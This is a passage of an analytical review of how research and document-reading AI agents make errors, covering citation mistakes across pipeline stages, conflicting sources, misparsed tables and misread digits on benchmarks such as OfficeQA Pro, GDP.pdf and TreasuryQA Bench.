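| Reporter (drafts the chapters) | GPT-5 mini | 61.6% | 47.4% |
| Orchestrator | GPT-5 | 16.8% | 52.6% |
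| **TrajectoryKit** | | | |
| Summaries of one page | gpt-oss-20b | 14.9% | 0% |
| Researcher | gpt-oss-20b | 50.0% | 0% |
| Orchestrator | gpt-oss-20b | 92.5% | 100% |

For each query, AI-Q's search service returns text snippets from the top three pages and one written summary of all three. The snippets had mistakes 3.8 per cent of the time and the summaries 62.0 per cent. That gap overstates the danger of combining pages, because the snippets are copied text and were given an easier test.

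It is fairer to compare AI-Q's summaries with those that the other two systems wrote from single pages. MS-Agent's summaries had a mistake in 0.9 per cent of sentences (1 of 110) and TrajectoryKit's in 14.9 per cent. Both rates are far below AI-Q's 62.0 per cent, although different models wrote the summaries.

AI-Q's poor summaries did little damage to its reports. Hirsch and colleagues traced about 236 errors, of which 200 began with the orchestrator, 35 with the researcher and one with a summary, presumably the Space Force claim. The researcher may have left most of the bad sentences out of its notes. Later mistakes may also have kept some of them from being traced.

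The orchestrator has a lower mistake rate but accounts for most of the errors because it writes the report itself. A bad sentence in a researcher's note affects the report only if the orchestrator uses it.

About 70 per cent of the AI-Q orchestrator's errors concerned citations rather than content. Of the sentences that needed citations, the final citations supported 58.7 per cent in AI-Q, 28.5 per cent in MS-Agent and 7.1 per cent in TrajectoryKit. MS-Agent lost some of its score by citing internal note numbers that readers can't look up. TrajectoryKit's problem was worse because 95 per cent of its errors were hallucinations, often precise statistics attached to sources that don't contain them.

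All these figures cover only running text. Hirsch and colleagues left out tables, so they would not have caught a number placed in the wrong table cell.

### Position in the pipeline or strength of the model?

In two of the systems, hallucinations made up a smaller share of later components' mistakes. In AI-Q, they accounted for 79 per cent of the researcher's mistakes and 31 per cent of the orchestrator's. In MS-Agent, the shares were 92 per cent for the researcher, 78 per cent for the reporter and zero for the orchestrator. But the orchestrators also ran the strongest models, and Hirsch and colleagues think this is a more likely explanation than their later position.

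MS-Agent allows a rough check because its researcher and reporter both run GPT-5 mini. Multiplying each component's mistake rate by the share of its mistakes that were hallucinations gives an estimate of 43 per cent of sentences for the researcher and 48 per cent for the reporter, which works later.

Model strength doesn't fully explain how many mistakes each component made, though. GPT-5 nano, the smallest model in MS-Agent, made the fewest mistakes of any component in the study. Its task, summarising a single page, was also one of the easiest.

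TrajectoryKit uses the same model throughout, and its mistake rate rose from 14.9 per cent for summaries of single pages to 50.0 per cent for notes and 92.5 per cent for reports. Hallucinations were the most common mistake at every stage, so stricter citation requirements for the report can't account for the rise. The rise fits the idea that combining more material is harder, although writing a report also differs from summarising a page in other ways.

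AI-Q would allow a better test. According to its documentation, NVIDIA's *Deep Researcher Agent*, users can choose a model for each role, and the researcher and planner default to the orchestrator's model. Someone could run the system once with GPT-5.2 in all three roles and once with Nemotron. The search summaries would need a separate test because an outside service writes them.

### Going back to the original text

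Hirsch and colleagues tried two changes to AI-Q on 50 questions. One replaced the researcher's notes with the snippets they were based on, so the orchestrator worked from the original text of the pages. The other told the orchestrator not to use uncited information.

Both changes raised the share of sentences with adequate citations by about five points, from 64.5 per cent to 69.7 and 69.6. Each figure has a standard error of three to four points, so the gain could be due to chance. The share of citations relevant to their sentences rose from 87.6 per cent to 94.1 with snippets and to 91.0 with the instruction. There was no clear change in the quality of the reports.

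The instruction worked less well than those averages suggest. Sentences with no citation fell from 48 to 13 per cent of the orchestrator's errors, but citation errors of all kinds fell only from 70 to 60 per cent. Other citation errors must have risen from about 22 to 47 per cent, perhaps because the orchestrator added citations that didn't cover the whole sentence.

*Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (Liu, 2026) gives stronger evidence for going back to the original. Liu built 56 small text games with hidden rules and compared two ways of playing them. Either a single agent played a game eight times and kept its whole history, or eight agents played once each and passed a note of at most 300 characters to the next. After eight plays, the chain did about as well as the single agent had after four.

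In a variant, the writer of each note could read the records of all earlier games as well as the previous note and its own game. This recovered 70 to 82 per cent of the loss on the games where the chain had lost the most, with the same 300-character limit. Telling the writer to record its evidence or revise the inherited note changed little.

Every agent in a chain ran the same model, so a weak model early in the chain can't explain the loss. The loss appeared with all six models that Liu tested, including GPT-6.1 Sol. But these agents had to work out rules, whereas a researcher agent mostly passes on facts it has read, and research notes are usually longer than 300 characters, so the size of the loss may well be different in a research report.

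### Contradictions that the report ignores

Besides their search agents, Yu and colleagues studied two frameworks that write reports. Each framework wrote one report for each of the 100 tasks in DeepResearch Bench, and GPT-5 labelled the errors. A report can have more than one label.

| | open-deep-research, running GPT-5 | step-deep-research, running Step-3.5-Flash |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neglected contradictions or relied too much on one source | 10 | 23 |
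| Unsupported synthesis | 25 | 80 |
| Drift from the request | 51 | 7 |
| No error | 44 | 13 |

Yu and colleagues attribute these profiles to the frameworks. They say one follows the user's instructions less closely as material piles up, and the other invents content to fill the required structure. But the frameworks ran different models, so the profiles could come from either the frameworks or the models. GPT-5 also judged reports it had written, again without a published human check.

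They warn that step-deep-research is prone to neglecting contradictions and inventing content in the same report. Of its 23 reports that neglected contradictions, 18 also had unsupported content. But 80 per cent of all its reports had unsupported content, so chance alone would predict about 18. The link looks stronger for open-deep-research, where 9 of the 10 reports that neglected contradictions also had unsupported content and chance would predict two or three.

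Nobody counted the reports whose sources disagreed, so the counts of 10 and 23 don't measure how well either framework handles a contradiction. The label also covers reports that merely relied on one source. *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (2025) separates these problems better, with one category for failing to align sources and another for failing to cross-check them before writing.

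One of Yu and colleagues' cases shows a clear conflict. The task was to find evidence on whether an airport with 500,000 passengers a year brings measurable benefits to its region. For Rapid City Regional Airport, a search snippet put direct spending at $295 million in 2023, but the system's report put it at $153 million and didn't mention the other figure. The report also quoted two rates, 0.0114 and 0.005 jobs per departing seat, which would give 5,700 and 2,500 jobs for 500,000 seats, but it estimated 1,560.

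### How to handle a conflict

Sources can seem to disagree because they describe different things. Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *DRAGged into Conflicts*, found search snippets that dated Toyota's beginnings to 1933, 1937 and 1955. The full articles were about different events, such as the founding of a division or the release of a car. So an agent should first check the scope of each claim, then its date and the authority of its source. The right answer depends on what it finds:

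| Reason for the conflict | Example from Cattan and colleagues | What to write |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Different scope | Toyota began in 1933, 1937 or 1955 | Give each date with the event it refers to |
| Different dates | 35, 37 or 38 countries recognise same-sex marriage | Use the latest count and state its date |
| An unreliable source | One page gives the date of a TV season's last episode as its release date | Check a better source and leave out the wrong date |
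| Real disagreement | Sources differ on whether fasting helps people with diabetes | Report the positions and who holds them |

In the airport case, the agent should have opened the studies behind both spending figures to check which year and kinds of spending each figure covers. If that didn't explain the difference, the agent should have reported both figures and stated that it couldn't reconcile them. An orchestrator can make this comparison only if the notes still contain the dates and definitions.

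Models in 2025 often chose the wrong kind of answer. Cattan and colleagues tested them on 458 questions with real search results. When the sources truly disagreed, Gemini 2.5 Flash with extended reasoning presented the disagreement properly only 36.2 per cent of the time. Asking it to name the type of conflict before answering raised this to 73.3 per cent. *From Evidence to Judgment* (2025) similarly has the model assess every document, name the type of conflict and then answer accordingly.

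Naming the conflict helps only if the agent notices it. *DRNOISE* (2026) tested this with 100 tasks that required combining several records to reach the correct answer. In one task, the agent had to find the supplier that held a current safety certificate and delivered all its March shipments on time. *DRNOISE* kept all the records and added one document that directly named the wrong supplier.

GPT-5.4's accuracy fell from 81.7 to 15.7 per cent, and Gemini 3.5 Flash's from 96.3 to 26.0. In a single run with GPT-5.4, the agent found at least one true record on every task, but its average number of searches fell from 7.1 to 4.5. It retrieved the complete set of records on only 16 tasks, down from 45. The agent didn't necessarily stop too early when its set was incomplete, because it can take fewer records to show that the document is wrong than to find the right answer. In at least two cases,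 though, the agent had already retrieved records that contradicted the document and still gave the false answer.

The false document's apparent authority made some difference. Of the 81 tasks that GPT-5.4 had solved without the document, it switched to the false answer on 54.3 per cent when the claim came from an anonymous forum post, 84.0 per cent when it came from a trade publication and 82.7 per cent when it came from an audit report. Relying on an audit report is fairly reasonable, but the agent adopted the false answer about as often when the source was a trade publication.

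A general instruction to verify evidence raised the number of correct answers from 12 to 28 out of 100. Instructions to check summaries against records raised it to 64 and 67, but these were written with knowledge of the trap. When GPT-5.4 received all the records directly, along with the false document, it answered 91 of the 100 tasks correctly.

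## Reading the wrong cell: OfficeQA Pro and GDP.pdf

An agent can find the right document, ignore the misleading ones, and still copy the wrong number out of a table. The number's meaning depends on its row label, the headings above it, and often a note about units at the top of the page. A person can see from the layout which labels and notes apply to the number, but a model that receives the table as text depends on the parser to preserve those connections.

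### How a table comes apart

Printed tables save space in ways that parsers can misread. A merged cell puts one heading, such as "2022", over two columns, and a parser may attach it only to the left one. When headings are stacked, with years above regions for example, a parser that keeps only the bottom headings gives several columns the same name. If a table runs over a page break, its second half may have no headings. A parser can also read a footnote marker as part of the number beside it, so that 52 with note 1 becomes 521, or place the note far from the figure it qualifies.

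Blank cells also cause errors. Suppose Halden, the invented toolmaker, publishes this table of sales in millions. The cell for garden-tool exports in 2022 is blank because Halden exported none that year.

| | 2022 | | 2023 | |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| | Home | Export | Home | Export |
| Hand tools | 110 | 70 | 115 | 85 |
| Power tools | 160 | 90 | 180 | 100 |
| Garden tools | 50 | | 52 | 20 |
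| Total | 320 | 160 | 347 | 205 |

A faulty parser drops the blank and closes the gap, which moves two of the garden tools figures one column to the left:

| | 2022 Home | 2022 Export | 2023 Home | 2023 Export |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Garden tools | 50 | 52 | 20 | |

Someone asks how much home sales of garden tools changed in 2023. The agent finds the right report, table and row, and takes 50 and 20 from the two "Home" columns. It calculates (20 − 50) / 50 and answers that sales fell by 60 per cent. Sales actually rose by 4 per cent, from 50 to 52.

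This would count as a comprehension failure under MADQA's rule, although the agent correctly read the text it had. The agent could have caught the error by adding up the column, which now comes to 315 instead of the printed total of 347.

### OfficeQA Pro

Opsahl-Ong, Singhvi and colleagues (2026), in *OfficeQA Pro*, measured how much parsing matters. They work at Databricks, which sells a document parser. Their test has 133 questions about the US Treasury Bulletins, statistical reports issued monthly from 1939 to 1982 and quarterly after that. The collection has 89,000 pages and more than 26 million numbers. Many tables have several layers of headings, and the pre-1996 issues are scans.

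One question asks for US defence spending in every month of 1940 and 1953, then for the difference between the two annual totals after adjusting for inflation. Nearly all the answers are numbers, and the main scores count only exact matches.

The agents were Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each running in its maker's harness with file search, a command line and web access. They received either all the bulletins or only the relevant pages (oracle retrieval), as original PDFs or as the output of Databricks' parser. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

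| | All bulletins, PDFs | All bulletins, parsed | Right pages, PDFs | Right pages, parsed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 48.1 | 54.1 | 60.9 | 66.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 36.1 | 56.4 | 54.9 | 65.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18.1 | 29.3 | 39.1 | 46.6 |
| Average | 34.1 | 46.6 | 51.6 | 59.6 |

This design separates parsing from searching. Parsed text raised average accuracy by 8.0 points when the agents already had the right pages and by 12.5 points when they had to search. The gain was probably larger with searching because an agent can't search a scan that hasn't been turned into text. Parsed text also cut Claude's average time per question from 31 minutes to 5 when Claude had to search.

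Even when given the right pages and parsed text, the agents got 40 per cent of the questions wrong. Opsahl-Ong and colleagues attribute most of these errors to rounding too early or using the wrong formula, though some came from taking the wrong cell. Better parsing could reduce the error rate a little further, because the parser made errors and left out charts.

GPT-5.4 gained far more from parsed text than Claude did when both had to search. About 90 per cent of GPT-5.4's tool calls on the PDFs used OCR and PDF programs, while about two-thirds of Claude's used the reading tool built into its harness. So the value of a good parser seems to depend on how well the agent can read pages without one.

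The comparison probably exaggerates the gain for modern documents. Many of the PDFs came with an embedded text layer, which Opsahl-Ong and colleagues removed. An agent in an office could normally use that text.

The abstract reports an average relative gain of 16.1 per cent from parsing, but this matches the table only for agents that already had the right pages. For agents that had to search, the same calculation gives 43.7 per cent.

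### Forty to fifty per cent of what?

Opsahl-Ong and colleagues also write that agents using the original PDFs had a "40–50% failure rate", which they attribute to parsing errors such as misread numbers and misaligned tables. They don't define the percentage or explain how they determined the causes.

The figure can hardly be a share of all questions for Claude. Claude got 52 per cent of questions wrong when it searched the PDFs, so nearly all of its errors would have to come from parsing, yet parsed text lowered its error rate by only 6 percentage points. The figure is more likely a share of wrong answers, but even that is hard to reconcile with the scores. Across the three agents, parsed text reduced the number of wrong answers from 263 to 213, a net fall of 19 per cent.

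Both figures could be right, because an agent that gets a correct table may still use the wrong formula, and the new parser may introduce a different error. The 19 per cent figure is safer for judging what this parser would fix because it comes directly from the scores.

A table from the February 1950 bulletin shows how a few parsing errors can lead to wrong answers. The original gives budget expenditures by month from January 1940 to December 1943. The parsed version has errors in two of the 48 months, July 1941 and May 1942. If both errors are in the column that an agent adds up by year, two of its four annual totals will be wrong.

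The choice of parser also makes a large difference. Opsahl-Ong and colleagues built their own agent and ran it with the same three models on the output of three parsers. Average accuracy was 50.4 per cent with Databricks' parser, 38.4 with the open-source Docling and 31.1 with unstructured.io. Databricks has an interest in this result, but it had dropped every question that two earlier agents both solved using its parser's output, which should have put its own parser at a disadvantage.

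A table can also lose its headings after parsing. In one test, a program split the parsed text into passages of up to 1,024 tokens for semantic search, and some passages contained the middle of a table without its headings. Adding details such as the document's name, its date and the table's title to each passage raised average accuracy from 37.1 to 44.3 per cent.

Once the text keeps the headings, their format seems to matter less. The researchers compared HTML, which can represent merged headings directly, with a simpler format that writes out each column's layers of headings, as in "Sept 30, 1990 > Currency > Total". HTML did better with 7 of the 11 models, but its average was slightly lower, at 43.1 per cent against 43.5 for the simpler format.

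### Newer scores and a second version

Newer models have done better on the original questions. OpenAI's *Databricks brings GPT‑5.5 to enterprise agent workflows* (2026) reports a score of 50 per cent for GPT-5.5. Parsewise, a company with a competing agent, reports 52.6 per cent for GPT-5.5, 57.9 for Claude Fable 5 and 58.6 for its own system, all on the full collection.

OpenAI also reports 46 per cent fewer errors than GPT-5.4, which doesn't fit these scores. The rise from GPT-5.4's 36.1 per cent to 52.6 per cent means 46 per cent more correct answers but only 26 per cent fewer errors, so someone may have confused the two.

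Databricks' *Introducing OfficeQA Pro V2* describes a new test with 90 questions about federal accounts from 1793 to 2024. Each question needs 6.7 documents on average, compared with about two in the original. One asks what John Jay earned as Chief Justice in the second half of 1793. The page lists four payments, some marked "do." (ditto), which the agent has to interpret from the preceding row. It then has to leave out the payments from the first half of the year.

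Four leading models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, averaged 37.5 per cent in their makers' harnesses and 52.8 per cent in Genie, Databricks' agent, where the best model reached 60 per cent. The winning team in a competition on the same questions reached 63.3 per cent. Genie uses Databricks' parser but also changes the rest of the harness, so the 15.3-point gain can't be credited to parsing alone. Databricks reports that agents still make parsing errors, fail to follow changes in accounting conventions and mistake what a category includes.

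### GDP.pdf

OfficeQA Pro draws all its documents from one kind of publication. *GDP.pdf* (Garre, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026) contains 100 questions from professionals in ten fields, including insurance, construction and healthcare, each with a PDF from the professional's own work. It includes only questions on which at least two leading models made a serious mistake, such as a wrong answer or an invented claim.

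The models received the question and the original PDF but no tools, so there was no search that could fail. For each question, an expert wrote a list of yes-or-no criteria. Gemini 3.5 Flash checked them one at a time, without access to the PDF or a reference answer. If an answer has *K* criteria and *g*ⱼ is 1 when it meets criterion *j* and 0 when it doesn't, its rubric score is

*s* = (1/*K*) × Σ *g*ⱼ, summed over *j* = 1 to *K*

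An answer passes only if *s* = 1, so one that meets nine of ten criteria fails.

In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol led the 17 models with a pass rate of 30.7 per cent, averaged over five runs. Claude Fable 5 followed with 29.8 per cent and GPT-5.5 with 26 per cent, and three models passed only 2 per cent. The leaderboard gives pass rates but no rubric scores, so it doesn't show whether many of the failed answers were nearly right. The researchers chose questions that models had failed, so the rates are low by design and don't show how often a model would fail at ordinary document work.

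The most common error was reading the wrong cell, row or column, especially in tables with merged cells or stacked headings. One question asked how the costs of a benefits plan change when an employee adds a dependent. The table groups employees by length of service. One model used the wrong group, and another chose the right group but gave numbers that weren't listed for it.

Another question involved valuing a house from recent sales nearby. Three of the sales had "PENDING" in the column for registration dates. Their prices were already final, but every model in the first round of testing treated the word as a reason to doubt them.

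Garre and colleagues checked the failures they describe by hand but don't report how many there were of each kind. They asked contributors for questions that test particular skills, and two of the eleven skills concern tables. The frequency of table errors therefore partly reflects how many table questions they collected.

The test also doesn't show whether the parser or the model was at fault. Each company's service processes the PDF in its own way before the model answers. The model that gave numbers from outside the right group may have received a scrambled table, or it may have misread a good one. Running the same questions on tables that someone had typed out and checked would show which happened.

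Some errors came from footnotes rather than from misread rows or columns. For one question, models had to name the first five companies to offer paid bereavement leave. A footnote corrects Mastercard's date, which removes it from the first five, but most models ignored the note. The correction would be harder to miss if a parser placed it next to Mastercard's date.

### When prior knowledge overrides the document

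A model can also answer from its training even when the document contradicts it. Another GDP.pdf question was how to shape a drill for cutting holes in pipe made of a particular titanium alloy. Every model recommended brad-point bits, which have a sharp central tip. This is reasonable general advice, but the document warns against using them for this job.

Garre and colleagues conclude that models tended to follow their prior knowledge when it conflicted with the document. That is plausible, but a model that missed the warning could give the same answer. A simple check would be to give the models only the passage with the warning. Models that still recommended brad-point bits would be overriding the document, while those that changed their answer had probably missed the warning the first time.

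This kind of error is hard to notice with figures because a remembered number may be close to the right one. On OfficeQA Pro, models without documents gave the exact answer less than 3 per cent of the time, but came within 5 per cent on 17 to 24 per cent of questions. For one question about the federal debt, they used figures from the White House budget office and the wrong definition of debt. The result was only about 0.5 per cent off, so someone who didn't look up the Treasury's figure would have no reason to doubt it.

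### Right table, wrong row

Some errors remain even when the parser has read the document correctly. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FinanceComplexQA*, tested agents and simpler search systems on 2,026 questions in Chinese and English about 1,009 financial documents. They describe systems that found the right table but read the wrong row, or found a passage about the right company but overlooked the period. Other systems took a figure for the whole group instead of one division, or lost the minus sign from a cash flow. The study has no counts for these errors.

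Its scores offer some support for preserving the layout. PageIndex, a search system that keeps track of pages and the text around tables, scored 66.9 per cent on the English questions, against 59.9 for a simpler system called LightRAG. PageIndex ran on GPT-5.4 and LightRAG on the newer GPT-5.5, so the lead didn't come from a newer model. But PageIndex scored slightly lower than LightRAG on government fiscal bulletins, at 37.7 per cent against 41.5. Codex, an agent that could plan and check intermediate evidence, ran on the same model as LightRAG and scored 70.4 per cent on those bulletins.

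The scores for the fiscal bulletins may be unreliable. A person who answered 50 of those questions scored 0 per cent after more than eight hours, which suggests a problem with the reference answers or the grading. The main text describes the documents as real, but the appendix includes instructions for a model to write documents around existing questions and answers. At least some of the documents may therefore be artificial, with cleaner tables than a scanned report would have.

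Opsahl-Ong and colleagues provide better evidence that similar labels can cause errors on their own. They gave three people the right PDF pages for 30 questions from a wider set that included easier ones. The people saw the whole page as printed, so no parser had moved the numbers. They answered 51.1 per cent correctly, compared with an average of 71.1 per cent for the three agents on the same PDFs. The people's most common mistake was to pick a figure for a slightly different quantity, such as "Total Public Debt Securities" instead of total interest-bearing public debt.

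An agent with a perfect copy of the page can also answer wrongly if a later document has replaced its figures. The September 2013 bulletin gave amounts that the United States owed to foreigners in March, May and June, and the December issue revised them. Agents often used the first plausible figure they found, even when told to use the latest one. Attempts to make them check for revisions often led them to search repeatedly, fill their context and lose track of results they had already confirmed.

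Parsewise argues that 15 of the official OfficeQA Pro answers are out of date because later bulletins revised the figures. With its corrections, Parsewise's score would rise from 58.6 to 69.9 per cent, but Databricks was still checking them when Parsewise published its results. If the corrections are right, the people who wrote and checked the official answers missed a revision in about one question in nine.

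## Misread digits and ignored totals: TreasuryQA Bench

A table can have every row, column and heading in place and still contain a wrong digit. *TreasuryQA Bench* (Tambi, Shayegan and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 70 questions about old US government accounts. Each answer is a single exact figure, and one wrong digit is often enough to make it wrong. Ten agents tried every question three times, for a total of 2,100 attempts. The best agent answered correctly in 64.8 per cent of its attempts and the worst in 16.7 per cent. The most common cause of failure was a misread digit.

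### Finding the volume and reading the page

The archive comes from the second version of OfficeQA Pro and holds 1,435 PDFs with 118,524 pages, most of them from the Treasury's yearly statements of receipts and spending. Databricks publishes parsed text with the PDFs, but the agents in this test got only images of the pages. Most of the scans have 150 pixels per inch, and the coarsest have 60. At 60 pixels per inch, a digit a tenth of an inch tall is six pixels high, and the stroke that separates an 8 from a 6 covers one or two pixels.

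The agents reached the files through a simulated copy of Dropbox. Dropbox's search covers file names and any text inside the files. Scans contain no text, so a search can find the 1945 volume by its name but can't find a table inside it. To read pages, an agent got a temporary download link and passed it to Reducto, a commercial service that turns chosen pages into text and tables. A volume can run to 1,000 pages, so agents had instructions to start from the contents or index and read small ranges. Some agents also opened pages as images and read them directly.

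The file names include the year, so agents typically chose a volume and sent it to Reducto within a minute. Most of the difficulties came later. The table gives the percentage of attempts solved and the median time per attempt.

| | Solved | 95% interval | Clear scans | Very blurry scans | Minutes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 64.8 | 55.7 to 73.3 | 62 | 60 | 5.3 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 60.0 | 50.0 to 70.0 | 55 | 50 | 16.8 |
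| GPT-6.1 Sol | 51.4 | 41.0 to 61.4 | 73 | 25 | 11.2 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 51.0 | 40.5 to 61.4 | 55 | 37 | 10.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 41.9 | 31.9 to 51.9 | 54 | 12 | 3.0 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 37.1 | 28.1 to 46.2 | 40 | 20 | 8.8 |
| Kimi K3 | 27.6 | 18.6 to 36.7 | 40 | 5 | 7.6 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 27.1 | 19.0 to 35.7 | 37 | 7 | 12.8 |
| Grok 4.7 | 18.1 | 11.4 to 25.2 | 21 | 3 | 7.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 16.7 | 10.0 to 24.3 | 24 | 3 | 2.4 |

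The intervals are wide because there are only 70 questions. No agent is significantly ahead of the one just below it. The whole gap between Opus and Argon comes from four questions that Opus always solved and Argon never did.

Every agent did worse on very blurry scans than on clear ones, but for Opus the difference was only two points, and its best score, 72 per cent, was on the moderately blurry group. GPT-6.1 Sol fell from 73 to 25 per cent. Some of that fall may be due to the questions rather than the scans. Sol was the best agent on the eleven questions that ask for a statistic or a choice over many years, with 78.8 per cent, and none of those questions has a very blurry scan.

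### A faint 8 in the 1945 accounts

One question asks for the combined balance, to the cent, in the unemployment trust fund accounts of the States and Territories on 30 June 1945, excluding the railroad account. The answer is on PDF page 668 of a 766-page volume, in a row labelled "Subtotal". The "Total" row below it includes the railroad account, so an agent that uses that figure is wrong by more than $600 million.

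In the right cell, one digit is faint:

6,679,29?,407.45

It looks like a 6. The rest of the table makes it possible to work out what it should be. Receipts minus withdrawals must equal the balance:

9,010,689,947.62 − 2,331,391,540.17 = 6,679,298,407.45

The total for all accounts minus the railroad account must give the same balance:

7,315,691,196.62 − 636,392,789.17 = 6,679,298,407.45

The 51 State and Territory balances also add up to 6,679,298,407.45, so the digit is an 8. A misreading elsewhere on the page could make one of these sums wrong, but three sums that use different cells are very unlikely to all be wrong and still agree.

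The size of a mismatch also helps to locate the error. An agent that reads the digit as a 6 and then does the first subtraction finds that its figure is exactly $2,000.00 too low, which suggests that the thousands digit is off by two. The agent has to subtract withdrawals from receipts, which include the fund's earnings as well as deposits. If it subtracts them from deposits alone, it gets a balance about $470 million too low.

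Of the 30 attempts, 11 gave the right answer and 16 gave 6,679,296,407.45.

Looking the figure up elsewhere wouldn't have settled a question about $2,000. The US government's Social Security Bulletin (1947) gives the balance of the State accounts at the end of the same fiscal year as $6,679,108,000, about $190,000 below the figure in the 1945 volume. The two publications presumably kept their accounts differently, so the sums used to check the figure have to come from the same table.

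An error of $2,000 in $6.7 billion is harmless for many purposes, but a small error in an input can become a large one when the agent subtracts. Another question asks how much the appropriations for the State Department's foreign accounts changed from fiscal 1923 to fiscal 1924. They fell by $26,840.92, from $8,768,393.16 to $8,741,552.24. In seven attempts, the agent got a 1923 total that was $90,000, or 1 per cent, too low, and so reported a rise of $63,159.08.

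### When the printed figure is wrong

In the trust fund table, the printer got the number right and the scan obscured it. In seven of the 70 questions the printed figure itself disagrees with its own table. One of them asks for the percentage change in net spending on salaries and expenses at the Census Bureau from fiscal 1979 to fiscal 1980. The 1979 volume prints a subtotal of $50,521,194.74. The rows above it add up to $50,531,194.75, and the account's appropriation minus the amount withdrawn gives that figure too. The 1980 amount, $55,134,857.17, is $4,603,662.42 higher, which makes the increase

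4,603,662.42 / 50,531,194.75 ≈ 9.11%

With the printed subtotal it comes to 9.13 per cent. Seventeen of the 30 attempts gave 9.11 and eight gave 9.13.

Agents answered correctly in 24 per cent of attempts at the seven questions of this kind, against 41 per cent for the others. In most of the failures, the agent reported the printed figure. It is debatable whether all of these should count as failures. The instructions required agents to ground every figure in the documents and to use the latest revision, but included nothing about checking a figure against its table's totals. An accountant would probably want both numbers and a note about the discrepancy, but the test format allows only one number.

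### Why attempts failed

A language-model agent read the record of each of the 1,269 failed attempts and assigned it one main cause. An independent check of a sample of these labels matched 93 per cent of them. Misread digits caused 36 per cent of the failures and were the leading cause for seven of the ten agents. They affected 7 per cent of answers on clear scans and 56 per cent on very blurry ones. The most common misreading was confusing an 8 with a 6 or a 9. The next most common causes of failure were running out of time and then reporting a printed figure inconsistent with the totals.

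The label for misread digits covers two faults. The model may misread an 8 as a 6 in an image of the page, or Reducto may make that mistake and the model may copy the 6 from Reducto's text. Tambi and colleagues don't separate the two, but some of their other figures suggest that the error was often already in that text. Neither GPT-6.1 Sol nor GPT-5.6 Terra ever opened a page as an image, and they hardly ever ran OCR software of their own, so nearly all of their misread digits must have been in the text they received.

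The evidence that opening the page image helps is mixed. Agents solved 42 per cent of the attempts in which they looked at a page image and 29 per cent of the rest. Among attempts that lasted at least five minutes, the gap was smaller and could be due to chance. Gemini 3.8 Flash looked at the page in nearly all of its attempts on very blurry scans, but more than half of the answers it gave there still contained a misreading. Looking again may not help much when a digit is only six pixels high.

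### Argon's missing answers and Opus's wrong ones

The two leading agents, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5, failed in different ways. When Argon gave a number, it was right 83 per cent of the time, compared with 69 per cent for Opus. But Argon reached the 30-minute limit without an answer in 58 of its 210 attempts, much as GPT-5.5 often ran out of budget in AGORA. Opus was much faster, and half of its correct answers took five minutes or less.

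These percentages imply roughly the following counts:

| | Right | Wrong number | No number |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 136 | 61 | 13 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 126 | 26 | 58 |

Which agent is better depends on how much worse a wrong number is than a missing one. If a right answer is worth 1 point, a missing one 0, and a wrong one loses *w* points, Opus scores 136 − 61*w* and Argon 126 − 26*w*. Argon scores higher when *w* exceeds 10/35, or about 0.29. Someone who will use the figure without checking it would probably set *w* well above that. TreasuryQA Bench gives a wrong number and a missing one the same score, which favours Opus.

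More time might help Argon, though probably on fewer than the 58 questions where it timed out. Its work already contained the answer to only seven of them, and submitting those answers would have brought Argon to 133 correct, three short of Opus. It would still have had to find the answers to the other 51.

Speed alone isn't a sign of good work. Opus answered within three minutes in 56 attempts and got 40 of them right. Sonnet, Terra and Grok also often answered that quickly, but each was right in at most 40 per cent of those attempts.

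### Checks that agents made and didn't use

In 30 failed replies, the agent reported the printed figure even though its own check pointed to the right one. In one case, Opus wrote down the correct total and then added, "My answer uses the printed figure."

Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, found a similar gap between checking and correcting. They replayed ten agents' runs on command-line tasks up to the first complete solution and used the official test to determine whether it was correct. After reaching that solution, the agents checked their work in more than 99 per cent of cases. They detected 61.4 per cent of the wrong solutions and repaired 49.4 per cent of those they detected, so only about three wrong solutions in ten were fixed. Only about half of the solutions that passed the agents' own checks were correct.

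In the Treasury archive, the agent already had the right number and only needed to give it as its final answer. It lacked a rule for choosing between a figure on the page and one it had calculated. A sensible rule would be to open the page image when the two disagree. If the image shows a faint digit, the agent should report the calculated figure. If the image clearly shows a different number, the agent should report the calculated figure and note the misprint, unless the user has asked for figures as published.

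Still, those 30 replies are only 2.4 per cent of the failures. If all of them had used the calculated figure, the share of solved attempts would have risen from 39.6 to 41.0 per cent. Misread digits account for far more failures, about 457 attempts, and by the label's definition the agent hadn't checked these figures. Correcting every one would raise the share to 61 per cent. That is an upper limit, because some pages are so faint that the sums would contain misread digits too.

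Agents may skip the check because nothing looks wrong. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an experiment with faulty tools in which agents flagged an explicit error message in 91 per cent of trials but a plausible wrong value in only 59 per cent. An 8 misread as a 6 usually leaves a very plausible value. A harness could add up the columns of every table before the model reads it and mark any that don't match their totals. This would work well for the Treasury accounts, since nearly every table has totals, but it wouldn't catch an error in a figure that appears alone in a sentence.

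### Why a vote doesn't settle it

Asking several agents and taking the most common answer is a popular way to remove random errors. Suppose three agents are each right 65 per cent of the time, independently of one another. The chance that at least two are right is

0.65³ + 3 × 0.65² × 0.35 ≈ 0.72

and with more agents it rises towards 1. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) points out that guarantees of this kind assume independent errors, whereas language models often fail on the same cases.

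The Treasury agents very often gave the same wrong answers. Of the wrong numbers, 62 per cent had also been given by another agent. On the trust fund question, a vote over all 30 attempts would return the wrong digit by 16 votes to 11. The most common answer was wrong on 20 of the 70 questions, so a vote could solve at most 50, although at least one attempt was right on 68.

Two agents that independently invent a ten-digit figure will practically never invent the same one, so these matching errors must have a common cause. One is the faint digit, and another is Reducto, the OCR program that all ten agents used. If Reducto returned a 6, the agents' answers are partly repeats of a single reading. A vote between agents with different readers might do better, but Tambi and colleagues didn't test this, though it would be easy to do.

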